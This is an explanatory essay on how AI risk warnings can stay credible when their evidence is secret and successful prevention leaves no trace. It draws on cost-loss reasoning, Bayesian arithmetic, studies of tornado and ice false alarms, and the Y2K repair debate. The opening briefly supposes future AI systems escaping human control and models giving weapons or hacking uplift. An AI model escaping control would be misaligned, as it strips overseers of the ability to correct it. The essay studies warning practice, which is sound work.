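# Keeping AI risk warnings credible when the evidence is withheld and prevention leaves no trace

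## What hidden evidence and quiet outcomes do to trust

A risk warning is a claim that some harm is likely enough to justify acting before it happens. Weather services warn about storms, health agencies about epidemics, and security researchers about software flaws. AI companies and researchers warn that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or that future systems could escape human control. People act on a warning only if they believe whoever gives it, and warnings about AI are unusually hard to check.

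AI risk warnings are hard to check for two reasons. The people who give them often cannot publish their evidence, because it would help an attacker. And when others heed a warning and the precautions work, nothing visible happens, just as if there had never been any danger. These problems need different remedies. Having an independent expert read the evidence might persuade someone who doubts a warning because the evidence is secret, but it may not matter to someone who doubts the warning because nothing happened after the last three.

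### Evidence the public cannot see

Some evidence is dangerous only for a while. Publicly describing a flaw in a web browser gives attackers a method, but most of the danger is gone once the maker has repaired the flaw and users have installed the repair. Security researchers therefore use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software maker privately and publish only after a repair or a deadline, often 90 days, so doubters have to wait but eventually get the evidence. In the meantime, researchers can post a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the contents of a secret document so that anyone can later confirm that it is unchanged. The commitment shows that the document existed when the code was posted, but not that the document is correct.

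A working recipe for a more contagious virus may be as useful to an attacker in ten years as it is today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such material an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication would help someone cause harm. Many warnings about AI and biology concern uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than without it. A company can publish the uplift it measured, but it cannot safely publish all the tasks and answers that readers would need to judge the test. So it redacts passages from the public version of a document, or it arranges an external review, in which an outside body assesses evidence the public has not seen. Either way, the public cannot check the evidence itself and has to decide whom to trust.

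Other warnings don't rest on hidden evidence. A researcher who argues that AI systems much smarter than people would be hard to control is usually relying on published arguments, visible trends and personal judgment. Outsiders can check only the reasoning and how the researcher's earlier predictions turned out. Sympathizers mistakenly assume that insiders must know something terrible, while critics demand the release of evidence that does not exist. A single announcement can also mix warnings based on a software flaw that the company will describe next month, a biology test that it will never describe, and a forecast for 2030 that is only someone's opinion.

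How much the bare statement "we have evidence that we cannot show you" should move a listener depends on how readily people without such evidence would say the same. Suppose the listener starts at 50/50 on whether the evidence is real, and a warner with real evidence always speaks up. If bluffers speak up just as often, the listener should stay at 50%. If half of the bluffers would, belief should rise to about 67%. If the statement comes with an act that would lose the warner so much that only one bluffer in ten would go through with it, belief should rise to about 91%. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It supports a claim because someone who did not believe the claim would lose a lot by doing it. The real loss is hard to work out, since a company that delays a product may recover part of its loss through a week of admiring headlines.

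AI companies have a particular problem because the organization that gives the warning often also owns the model, runs the tests and picks the date of the announcement. In an opinion piece, *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, the blogger cablepull complains that the public "gets a warning, but not a neutral test" and that regulators get no test they could repeat. The piece does not show, or try to show, that any given warning was false. Its demand for such tests is reasonable for software flaws that have been repaired. For weapons knowledge, the demand can be met only in private, since a fully public and repeatable test of whether a model can teach someone to make a pathogen would itself be an information hazard.

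### Harms that do not arrive

A false alarm is a warning after which the event does not occur, whether or not the warning was reasonable when given. This definition deliberately includes lies, honest mistakes, sound warnings about a 10% risk that didn't materialize, and warnings that people heeded in time, all of which can look identical to outsiders. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms, and the cry-wolf effect is a fall in trust or compliance caused by earlier false alarms. Researchers have measured this effect for tornado and ice warnings, among others, but it is not automatic. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London, reports that people who understand why a single false alarm happened will usually respond as well to the next warning.

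Heeding a warning can make it look mistaken afterward. The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a danger small because preparation kept the damage small. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Kottke's *The Paradox of Preparation* collected remarks from doctors and journalists making roughly this point. Precautions can look like a waste before the event, because the danger is not yet visible, and again afterward, because the damage never came. According to *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterward.

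The idea is older than the pandemic. In a book first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people prophesy doom in order to avert it, so mocking the "alarmists" later, because things turned out all right, would be "the height of injustice" (the passage is reproduced in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*). The term "preparedness paradox" goes back at least to 1949, when General Omar Bradley used it at a congressional hearing for a different problem, that a country needs armed forces that are ready but can bankrupt itself paying for them. Similar terms are still used for other ideas. Day and Dennis, in *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, use theirs for credible warnings that business leaders do nothing about, which is nearly the reverse problem. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox" is the observation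 that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low or moderate risk, because so few people are at high risk.

Elections provide some evidence of how much the paradox matters in practice. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent on preparing. The paper estimated that a dollar of preparation saves about 15 dollars of later damage. Other research suggests that voters can value prevention. A survey-based study by Bechtel and Mannino, described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief, not to a lack of personal experience with disasters. Later work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor,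 summarized in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found more public interest in preparedness than legislators tend to assume. If lack of information is much of the trouble, explaining what a precaution achieved could help.

Research on near misses suggests the same. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) describes work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and take more risks. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened are less prone to this. An account of near-miss research on PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk, adds that telling people how the event almost caused harm makes them more likely to protect themselves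 next time. So people can become more or less cautious after the same quiet outcome, depending on what they hear about it.

Anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the harm. Testing that claim requires an estimate of what would have happened without the preventive action, based on evidence other than the absence of harm. That evidence can come from places that did not prepare, measurements taken before and after the precaution, or a well-tested physical model. Without such evidence, people can argue for decades about whether a repair was necessary, as they have about the year 2000 computer problem.

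### When a warning is worth giving

Weather forecasters have a standard rule, the cost-loss rule, for how likely a harm must be before someone should sound the alarm. Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss of L, and the harm has probability p. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of pL, while the precaution costs C whether or not the harm would have occurred. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL > C, or equivalently when p > C/L.

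With C = 1 and L = 20 the threshold is 5%. Now take a warner with perfect calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, who speaks up each time the risk stands at exactly 5%. Nothing will happen after 19 of every 20 warnings. Even after twenty independent warnings, the chance that not one of the events has occurred is about 36%. This warner has made no mistakes of any kind, and has a record that most people would call embarrassing. (If the precaution stops only 80% of the loss, the threshold goes up a little, to 6.25%.)

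Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. They price the villagers' response at 60 dollars (six people for an hour at 10 dollars each) and the wolf's damage at 600 dollars (three sheep at 200 dollars each). C/L is then 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false. The villagers in the fable gave up after two or three false alarms, so Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy may have overestimated how rational the villagers were. The 90% is an upper limit because some warnings will come when the risk is well above the threshold. If every forecast probability from 0 to 100% were equally common, only 45% of the alarms would be false. For rare catastrophes, nearly all forecasts are low, so the share of false alarms is much closer to the upper limit.

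The AI researcher Katja Grace applied the same reasoning to AI in an essay on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet. Grace argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, it is worth accepting up to ninety-nine false alarms to stop one attack. The boy in the fable was lying, but people now say "crying wolf" of anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. Grace thinks this makes people who see real risks from AI afraid to mention them, as if a movement could raise only one alarm and had to save it for an undeniable threat. A commenter on the essay called this attitude a reversal of Pascal's Wager (Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth acting on), because it means doing nothing about a catastrophe until one is more than 99.9% sure of it.

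Grace acknowledges that if a quiet outcome never counts against a warner, an alarmist can go on forever, explaining each time that the risk was always small. Grace proposes collecting many predictions from a person or movement and grading them together, without treating any one miss as a scandal. This is sensible but slow for the largest risks, and a forecast of human extinction will never build up a record of hits. People can still grade the nearer-term predictions that the same forecasters make.

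A different objection concerns what people mean when they shout "wolf". *Should we cry “wolf”?*, a separate post, asks whether to raise the alarm over a chihuahua-sized wolf, which stands for an AI system that is not yet dangerous. The post includes arguments for doing so: villagers who ignore this wolf may go on to ignore a corgi-sized one, and answering a small alarm is good practice. It also includes the argument that villagers who hear "wolf" expect a large animal that will eat them, and will think somebody lied. In the discussion under the post, one commenter took this last argument further, saying that people who shout "wolf" for any reason except believing there is one are no longer describing the world, but showing which side they are on or trying to get others moving. The villagers are then right to trust them less and, worse in this commenter's view, the shouters lose their own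 means of telling each other what is out there.

This objection is compatible with Grace's argument. Grace defends speaking up when the chance of danger is only 5%, while the commenter objects to calling a puppy a wolf or a 5% chance a certainty. Shouting "there is a one-in-twenty chance of a wolf" would satisfy both. Another commenter on the post similarly suggested dropping the fable and shouting "let's prepare for a real wolf", if that is what you mean.

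The people who warn and the people who respond may have different thresholds, which further complicates the rule. Suppose a wolf attack would be 100 times as bad for the shepherd as responding to an alarm, but only 10 times as bad for the neighbors, who own fewer sheep. The shepherd's threshold is then 1% and theirs is 10%. If the chance of an attack is 5%, the shepherd can rationally give a warning and still face the wolf alone, because the neighbors can rationally stay home. Stating the probability helps here too, since each listener can compare it with their own threshold.

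Roulston and Smith modelled whether a warner whose audience dislikes false alarms should wait until the risk is higher, assuming that compliance falls as the warning threshold falls. In their simplest version, where all forecast probabilities are equally common and a precaution costs little compared with the loss, this assumption raises the best threshold from near zero to about 58%. They note that this is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. This is a real argument for holding back, but it is weakest for the kind of event at issue in AI. When confident forecasts are rare and the audience is intolerant of false alarms, even the best threshold cut the average cost by less than 5%, because the audience responds only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur. The model is an illustration that assumes a curve for how people respond,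 and Roulston and Smith say that the true curve is poorly understood. They also note that a forecaster who gives probabilities has no need to adjust them to influence the audience.

### How far a quiet outcome should move belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much an observation should change someone's mind. The odds of one hypothesis against another after the observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second.

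Suppose a listener cannot tell whether warnings come from a careful warner, whose events have a true probability of 10%, or an alarmist, who talks the same way about events with a true probability of 1%. The listener starts at 50/50. A warning goes out, nobody acts, and nothing happens. This had a 90% chance under the careful warner and a 99% chance under the alarmist, so belief in the careful warner falls only slightly, to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. Ten quiet outcomes in a row lower it to about 28%, and it takes 31 to push it below 5%. An event is ten times as likely under the careful warner, so a single one after the ten quiet outcomes raises belief from 28% to about 79%.

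Next, suppose that people do respond, and that prevention removes 80% of the risk. Each event the careful warner predicts now has a 2% chance of occurring, and each event the alarmist predicts has a 0.2% chance. Quiet outcomes are likely in both cases, so ten of them lower belief in the careful warner only to about 45%. If prevention were perfect, belief would not change at all. Quiet outcomes after effective prevention are therefore very weak evidence against the warner. They are not evidence in the warner's favor either, so a warner who cites them as vindication makes the same mistake as a critic who cites them as refutation.

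In the final case, the careful warner instead gives a 90% chance of harm, and no one acts. If the warner is right, a quiet outcome had only a 10% chance, so one such outcome lowers belief in the warner from 50% to about 9%.

| What the careful warner claimed | Precautions | Belief after one quiet outcome | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 48% | 28% |
| 10% | remove 80% of the risk | just under 50% | 45% |
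| 90% | none | 9% | practically zero |
| 90% | remove 80% of the risk | 45% | 12% |

One quiet outcome after a 90% claim damages credibility more than ten after a 10% claim. Confident wording does far more harm than repeatedly warning about things that do not happen. Someone who thinks a risk is 10% might say 90% to get attention. If nobody acts, then nine times in ten nothing happens, and the warner loses most of the audience's trust over a risk that may have been real.

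The arithmetic assumes that listeners know what probability the warner had in mind and how well the precautions worked, but often they know neither. A listener who wrongly thinks the precautions were useless will judge the warner by the harsher rows of the table when the milder ones apply, which is the preparedness paradox in numerical form. Vague wording doesn't solve this problem. "This could be catastrophic" fits any outcome, so it can never count against the speaker or help them build a track record, and a headline writer may well drop the "could".

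Experimental evidence supports stating the probability. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok 2018), students played 100 rounds of a cost-loss game for money. In each round a player could pay a fixed cost (25 tokens for some players, 75 for others) or risk losing 100. Some players saw the probability of the loss, some saw only a recommendation to pay or take the risk, and some saw both. When the forecast called for something other than the players' usual choice, as an alarm does, players who saw the probability switched correctly 88% of the time in the high-cost game and 94% in the low-cost game, compared with 62% and 68% for those who saw only the recommendation. Wrong forecasts reduced later compliance in every group, but more among players who had only the recommendation. When the forecast favored the usual choice, the recommendation alone did slightly better than the probability.

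The game is very different from an AI catastrophe, since losses came up in about half of the rounds, the stakes were small sums of money, and players saw the result within seconds. But it is relevant to warners who want to say "trust us, we did the analysis". In a second study, Bolton and Katok told some players exactly how the advice followed from the cost, the loss and the probability, but withheld the probability itself. They found little evidence that the explanation could replace the number. Players in the first study who got both the probability and the recommendation made the right switch 82% and 91% of the time, nearly as often as those who got the probability alone, so a warner can recommend an action as well as give the odds.

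## Tornado and ice warnings: what repeated false alarms do

Weather warnings are a good place to look for the cry-wolf effect, because forecasters issue thousands of them and it is clear within hours whether the storm came. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote about the effect in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) cites the book and says many weather safety professionals believe in the effect. The National Weather Service, which issues tornado warnings in the United States, counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. About three in four of its tornado warnings are false by this standard, so a strong cry-wolf effect would cause deaths.

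Most older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect. Newer studies disagree with the older ones and with each other, partly because they measured different things.

### Casualties and surveys

The most worrying finding is that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. Simmons and Sutter (2009) report this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which analyzed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 using a regression to hold other measured factors constant. A ratio one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average) went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The estimates vary because Simmons and Sutter calculated the local ratio over several different areas and periods, but the effect appeared each time. The national ratio fell during the study period, and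 they estimate that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

These are real deaths, which no laboratory can study, but casualty records do not show who heard a warning or what they did next. Simmons and Sutter infer that people in areas with high false-alarm ratios ignored warnings, and they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Areas also differ in ways that a regression may not capture, such as how used people are to storms. If one of those differences is correlated with the false-alarm ratio, the regression will attribute its effect on deaths to false alarms.

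Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in 17 counties within a few weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning and asked 804 people what they had done. They compared each county's actual false-alarm ratio over about three years with how often respondents thought false alarms happened, rated on a scale from 1 to 10.

Respondents' impressions bore very little relation to the records. About 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas had been false. The actual false alarm ratio in their county predicted whether they had acted on the recent warning, but their impressions did not. By the survey's estimates, a county ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

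Oddly, the ratio seems to affect what people do even though they do not notice it. Perhaps they learn from false alarms without keeping count. Or perhaps the counties differed in some other way, since with only 17 of them, a few unusual places could produce the whole pattern. The response rate was only 11%, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' residents. Trainor and colleagues call for "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

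They also asked people to describe a false alarm. About 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then weakened or changed course. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and some accused forecasters of lying. About 7% described siren tests and malfunctions. Someone who counts only careless or dishonest warnings as false alarms can truthfully report very few, even in a county where most of the predicted events never happen.

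Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016, with 4,162 participants. Participants estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, but the actual average for their counties was about 87%, and the two were practically uncorrelated. The actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning, but their estimates did. Believing that the ratio was ten points higher went with about 8% higher odds of reporting having acted, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Lim and colleagues find this puzzling. One possible explanation is that people who pay close attention to tornadoes notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

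Lim and colleagues asked participants how a false alarm would affect them, and 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings, and 55% would look for more information before deciding whether to act. After a false alarm, participants mainly felt relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning itself.

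The weakness of this study is that people reported their own behavior from memory, sometimes long afterward. The counties also all had high ratios (100% for about three in ten participants), so it is hard to tell what effect a low ratio would have. But the high ratios do not fully explain the conflict with the telephone survey. If the estimate by Trainor and colleagues held in the Southeast, the odds of taking any action would be about a third lower in a county with a 90% ratio than in one with a 70% ratio. The standard errors that Lim and colleagues report allow a fall of no more than about 12%.

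Consistent with Breznitz's work, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found in a large regional survey that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were also less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Cry-wolf effect |
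|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | actual ratio in the area | deaths and injuries | yes, large |
| Trainor and colleagues | actual ratio in the county | action reported within weeks | yes |
| Trainor and colleagues | respondent's impression | action reported within weeks | none found |
| Ripberger and colleagues | respondent's impression of accuracy | intended action in a hypothetical tornado | yes, through trust |
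| Lim and colleagues | actual ratio in the county | action recalled later | none found |
| Lim and colleagues | respondent's impression | action recalled later | slightly reversed |

People may believe false alarms are frequent because they already distrust forecasters. Someone who dislikes forecasters may say both that they are usually wrong and that it isn't worth taking cover, whatever the local record. Answers to questions about hypothetical tornadoes are likely to reflect this attitude. What people actually do also depends on practical matters. In the telephone survey, for example, households with an emergency plan were more likely to act. Studies that use the actual false alarm ratio avoid the problem of attitudes, but they compare places that also differ in other ways. None of these studies followed the same people through a run of false alarms.

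### The road-salting experiment

An experiment can avoid these problems by deciding at random who gets the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) put students in charge of salting a town's roads (details are in LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*). On each of 60 imaginary nights, students saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to spend $1,000 of play money on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Those who finished with enough play money won a few real dollars. Salting is worthwhile under the cost-loss rule when the chance of freezing is above 20%.

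Most of the students also got advice from a computer on whether to salt. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the computer recommended salting, which changed how many false alarms each group saw. Temperatures fell below freezing on 18 of the 60 nights for everyone.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights without advice to salt | False-alarm ratio |
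|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% |

LeClerc and Joslyn analyzed 354 of the 388 students, leaving out those who gave implausible temperature estimates or salted every night. Average trust in the forecasts rose as false alarms fell, from 2.33 on a six-point scale in the 10% group to 2.76 in the 40% group. But students followed the advice most at the 20% and 30% settings, and less at 10% and 40%. LeClerc suggests that misses may have lowered compliance in the 40% group, whose advice missed most of the freezing nights. This group reported the highest trust but complied the least, which is a reason to be careful with any study that measures only trust.

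A forecaster worried about false alarms might raise the warning threshold slightly, say from 20% to 30%. Among students who saw only the advice, this made no statistically significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality. Showing students in the 20% group the chance of freezing along with the advice improved both compliance and decisions. Their average expected cost fell from about $1,050 a night to $991, nearly halfway to the $920 they would have averaged by making the best choice every night. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, though this difference could be due to chance.

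Lim and colleagues describe the effect of false alarms in this experiment as "only moderate", but the experiment tested a narrow range of false alarm ratios. Even in the group with the fewest false alarms, more than half of the alarms were false, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when a warner's ratio rises from 10% to 60%, or from 70% to 99%. Fewer false alarms also always came with more misses, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two.

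### False alarms and missed events

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) did separate them, in an online experiment with 2,000 UK residents. In each of ten simulated seasons, participants started with 500 points (worth £5), saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, and said how much they would pay for protection. Extreme weather wiped out the points of anyone without protection. A forecast of 60% or more came with a warning.

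The first group got accurate forecasts. For the second group, the computer often gave a chance of 60% to 85% when the true chance was 15% to 40%, so 48% of its first nine seasons were false alarms, compared with 13% in the accurate group. The third group got forecasts that were too low, and 47% of its seasons were missed alarms, again compared with 13% in the accurate group. In the tenth season, everyone got an accurate forecast.

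After a warning in that last season, people who had seen accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, while those with a history of false alarms offered 305, about 8% less. This cry-wolf effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it lasted. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as those in the last three. Missed alarms made people more cautious. People who had experienced many of them offered 349 points after a warning. Without a warning, they offered 202, compared with 170 in the other two groups.

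The stated probability affected people's offers more than the history of errors did. Even people who had seen many false alarms offered more when the forecast probability was higher, and they adjusted their offers about as much as the accurate group did. People who had seen missed alarms adjusted less once they had a warning, so they were liable to overspend when the risk was only moderate.

The experiment took about ten minutes, so "persistent" means over nine rounds of a game, not over years. The computer also exaggerated the risk to the false-alarm group, whereas the road-salting students got their false alarms from honest advice to act on a fairly low risk. A small loss of trust in a forecaster who says 70% when the true chance is 25% is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how people would treat a forecaster who correctly says 25%.

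Weather services have to trade false alarms against misses. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the US false-alarm ratio for tornadoes fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, as forecasters put more emphasis on reducing it. Over the same period, the share of tornadoes they detected fell from 75% to 58%. For every 100 tornadoes, that is roughly 70 fewer false alarms and 17 more tornadoes without a warning. Some of the missed tornadoes were in the weakest class, so not all of the misses were serious.

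Researchers disagree about whether such a trade is worthwhile. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to warn of more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. Lim and colleagues, who found no clear harm from false alarms, advise forecasters who are unsure to issue the warning.

### Forecasts that change

Some forecasters hesitate to revise a forecast because they fear that people will trust them less if they do. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, tested this with 398 students who advised schools on whether to close for snow. In each of 130 rounds, students saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, gave their advice, and then learned how much snow had fallen on Wednesday.

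Errors reduced trust. For every inch by which Tuesday's forecast missed the actual snowfall, the odds of a lower trust rating rose by about 15%. Those odds fell by 7% or 8% for every inch by which Tuesday's forecast differed from Monday's, so revisions slightly increased trust. The effect of revisions surprised Burgeno and Joslyn, whose earlier experiments had found that revisions reduced trust, though by less than errors did. Those experiments used tightly controlled changes of about two inches, while this one used forecasts from a real storm in 2017, with revisions of up to eight inches. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that a revision may alert people to the uncertainty and lead them to decide more cautiously.

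Half of the students also saw the probability of six or more inches of snow, the level at which schools were supposed to close. These students trusted the forecasts more, made slightly better decisions, and lost less trust after errors. But the probabilities have to be informative. Adding them made no difference in an earlier experiment by Burgeno and Joslyn, in which heavy snow came half of the time regardless of the stated probability.

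The standard US tornado warning just marks an area on a map, without giving a probability, according to *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*.

### What applies to AI warnings

Fear of the cry-wolf effect is a weak reason to keep quiet about a real risk from AI. The effect was small in the experiment that isolated it best, and the results of field studies conflict on whether it exists. But all of this evidence comes from frequent warnings that were soon shown to be right or wrong. The students in Seattle saw 60 or 130 outcomes in one sitting. People may hear only a few warnings in a decade that AI could help a terrorist cause a pandemic, and may never learn whether any of them was right. Whoever gives these warnings therefore has few chances to regain lost trust.

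The National Weather Service can count its false alarms because every tornado warning specifies an area and a period. A vague AI warning specifies neither, so listeners will decide for themselves whether it was a false alarm, and the telephone survey suggests that they will use very different standards. People who warn about AI can avoid some of this disagreement by saying what they expect to happen and by when.

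AI risk warnings also come from a different kind of source. Burgeno and Joslyn distinguish "calculative" trust, which depends on things like past accuracy, from "relational" trust, which depends on the source's intentions and goals. They measured only calculative trust, and their imaginary forecaster had nothing to gain from a snow scare. The National Weather Service has no product to sell either, yet some people in the telephone survey talked about forecasters lying. An AI company that warns about its own model has much more to gain from attention, so its false alarms could damage trust more than these experiments suggest. A good forecasting record might not repair that damage, because people could think the company competent and still doubt its motives.

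Stating a probability has the most support of any practice, since it helped in both the salting and the snow experiments. A weather service can check its calibration by counting how often it snowed on the thousands of days when it forecast a 30% chance of snow. No one can check a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this way, so listeners may reasonably give that number less weight unless the warner has a good record on nearer-term predictions.

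The snow experiment also gives AI forecasters some reason to revise their predictions openly. The comparison is imperfect, because a snow forecast usually becomes more accurate as the day approaches, and the students seem to have known this. When a forecaster moves the expected arrival of dangerous AI from 2028 to 2032, listeners can't assume the new date is more accurate, so the forecaster needs to tell them what new evidence prompted the change.

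## The year 2000 computer problem: a repair remembered as a hoax

A tornado warning proves right or wrong within hours, but people still disagree about whether repairing the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, was worth the money. Everyone knew the date decades ahead. Governments and companies spent something like $200 billion or more on repairs, and the date passed quietly.

A program that stored years as two digits could find the age in 1999 of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from 99 to get 49. A year later, it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. The historian Zachary Loeb explains in *New Initials, Old Issues*, a May 2026 essay, that the program might then keep running despite the error, fill a database with wrong numbers, or stop working. It was nearly impossible to predict which would happen in a given system.

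Programmers in the 1960s left the century out of dates because computer memory was expensive. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US central bank in the 1990s, had written such programs himself and told Congress that it never occurred to anyone that they would last more than a few years (quoted in Thomas, 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*). A US government standard then adopted the practice in 1968, setting dates at six digits with two for the year, and a national standard of 1971 also allowed two-digit years. Both had caveats, such as using four digits for data that covered more than one century, but six-digit dates became the norm.

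In 1971 the computer scientist Robert Bemer advised "extreme caution" with two-digit years, and in 1979 he wrote more bluntly that programs might fail in 2000. Few people acted until 1993, when "Doomsday 2000", an article in the trade magazine *Computerworld*, got the industry's attention. Congress held its first hearing in 1996. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that, before approving their accounts, they would want proof that critical systems would keep working. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen to coordinate the work.

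Organizations had to list their systems, test them, and fix or replace the faulty ones. Some programmers expanded every year to four digits. Others used a cheaper method called windowing, in which a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999.

The US Commerce Department estimated that the repair cost the United States about $100 billion. Koskinen guessed that this was about half of the world's spending, which gives the figure of $200 billion, but other estimates go up to $500 billion. The true cost is hard to determine, partly because much of the money went on new equipment that organizations would have bought within a few years anyway.

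### What officials said and what people heard

Loeb summarizes a 1998 speech by Clinton as saying that the problem was real but fixable, and that lots of people were fixing it. Clinton said that an unrepaired fault might cause only "a rash of annoyances" but could also affect electric power. In early 1999, a report by a special US Senate committee, quoted in Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*, said that talk of the death of civilization was greatly exaggerated but called for more work to avoid serious disruption. By November 1999, Koskinen was telling Congress that the basic infrastructure was ready, though "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999).

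Officials were not always this measured. In June 1998 the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said that Y2K might be a bump in the road or might set off a major worldwide recession, a remark reproduced in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Koskinen said in a January 2000 interview, International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". A quiet New Year could not refute this conditional forecast, because people had not stopped work. But it is easy to remember the predicted disaster and forget the condition attached to it.

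The press also favored predictions of catastrophe. In *Y2K*, a KSJD radio interview transcript, Loeb points out that people sitting at computers fixing a large problem do not make exciting news. Sellers of survival kits had their own reasons to predict calamity, and a Halloween episode of *The Simpsons* showed planes falling from the sky. By the start of 1999, the people doing the repairs were mostly predicting minor disruption. MacGregor's chapter *Public response to Y2K* (2003) notes that newspaper predictions ranged from a day or two of trouble at the bank to failures of electricity, telephones and food distribution, so readers could find support for almost any belief.

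According to Koskinen, some people treated the government's forecast of scattered outages as a minority view. Quiggin (2005) adds in *The Y2K scare* that reporters gave plenty of space to both doomsayers and officials, but little to skeptics. The officials looked moderate next to the doomsayers, which made it easier to dismiss anyone who thought the official program was too big.

Some of the exaggeration may have been useful. Koskinen thought the publicity probably got more people to focus on the problem in the last months, and Thomas calls some exaggeration a necessary step to attract attention. There was no great panic, although some people stored water and canned food, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day. The harm came later, when people compared what happened with the wildest forecasts they could remember.

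### Was the repair needed?

The best argument against the repair is that those who did little also had few problems. Quiggin, an Australian economist, points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and that Eastern Europe and many poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year, but nothing serious happened in either country. Small businesses and schools that had made few preparations also reopened in January with few problems. If the fault was as dangerous as officials believed, these places should have had much more trouble than the United States or Australia.

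Quiggin had also made the prediction in advance. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, when many accounting systems would start to handle the 2000 financial year, which implied roughly twice as many failures from 2000 on. But as 1999 went on, no critical system was reported to have failed. By Gartner's ratio, that implied no failures later either, and in September Quiggin published an article titled "Y2K bug may never bite". He deserves credit for a public forecast that turned out right. His argument is strongest against extra spending in late 1999. It is much weaker evidence that the earlier work was unnecessary, because many of the systems that got through 1999 safely had already been repaired.

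Quiggin proposed repairing the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and using "fix on failure" everywhere else, which meant repairing things only after they broke.

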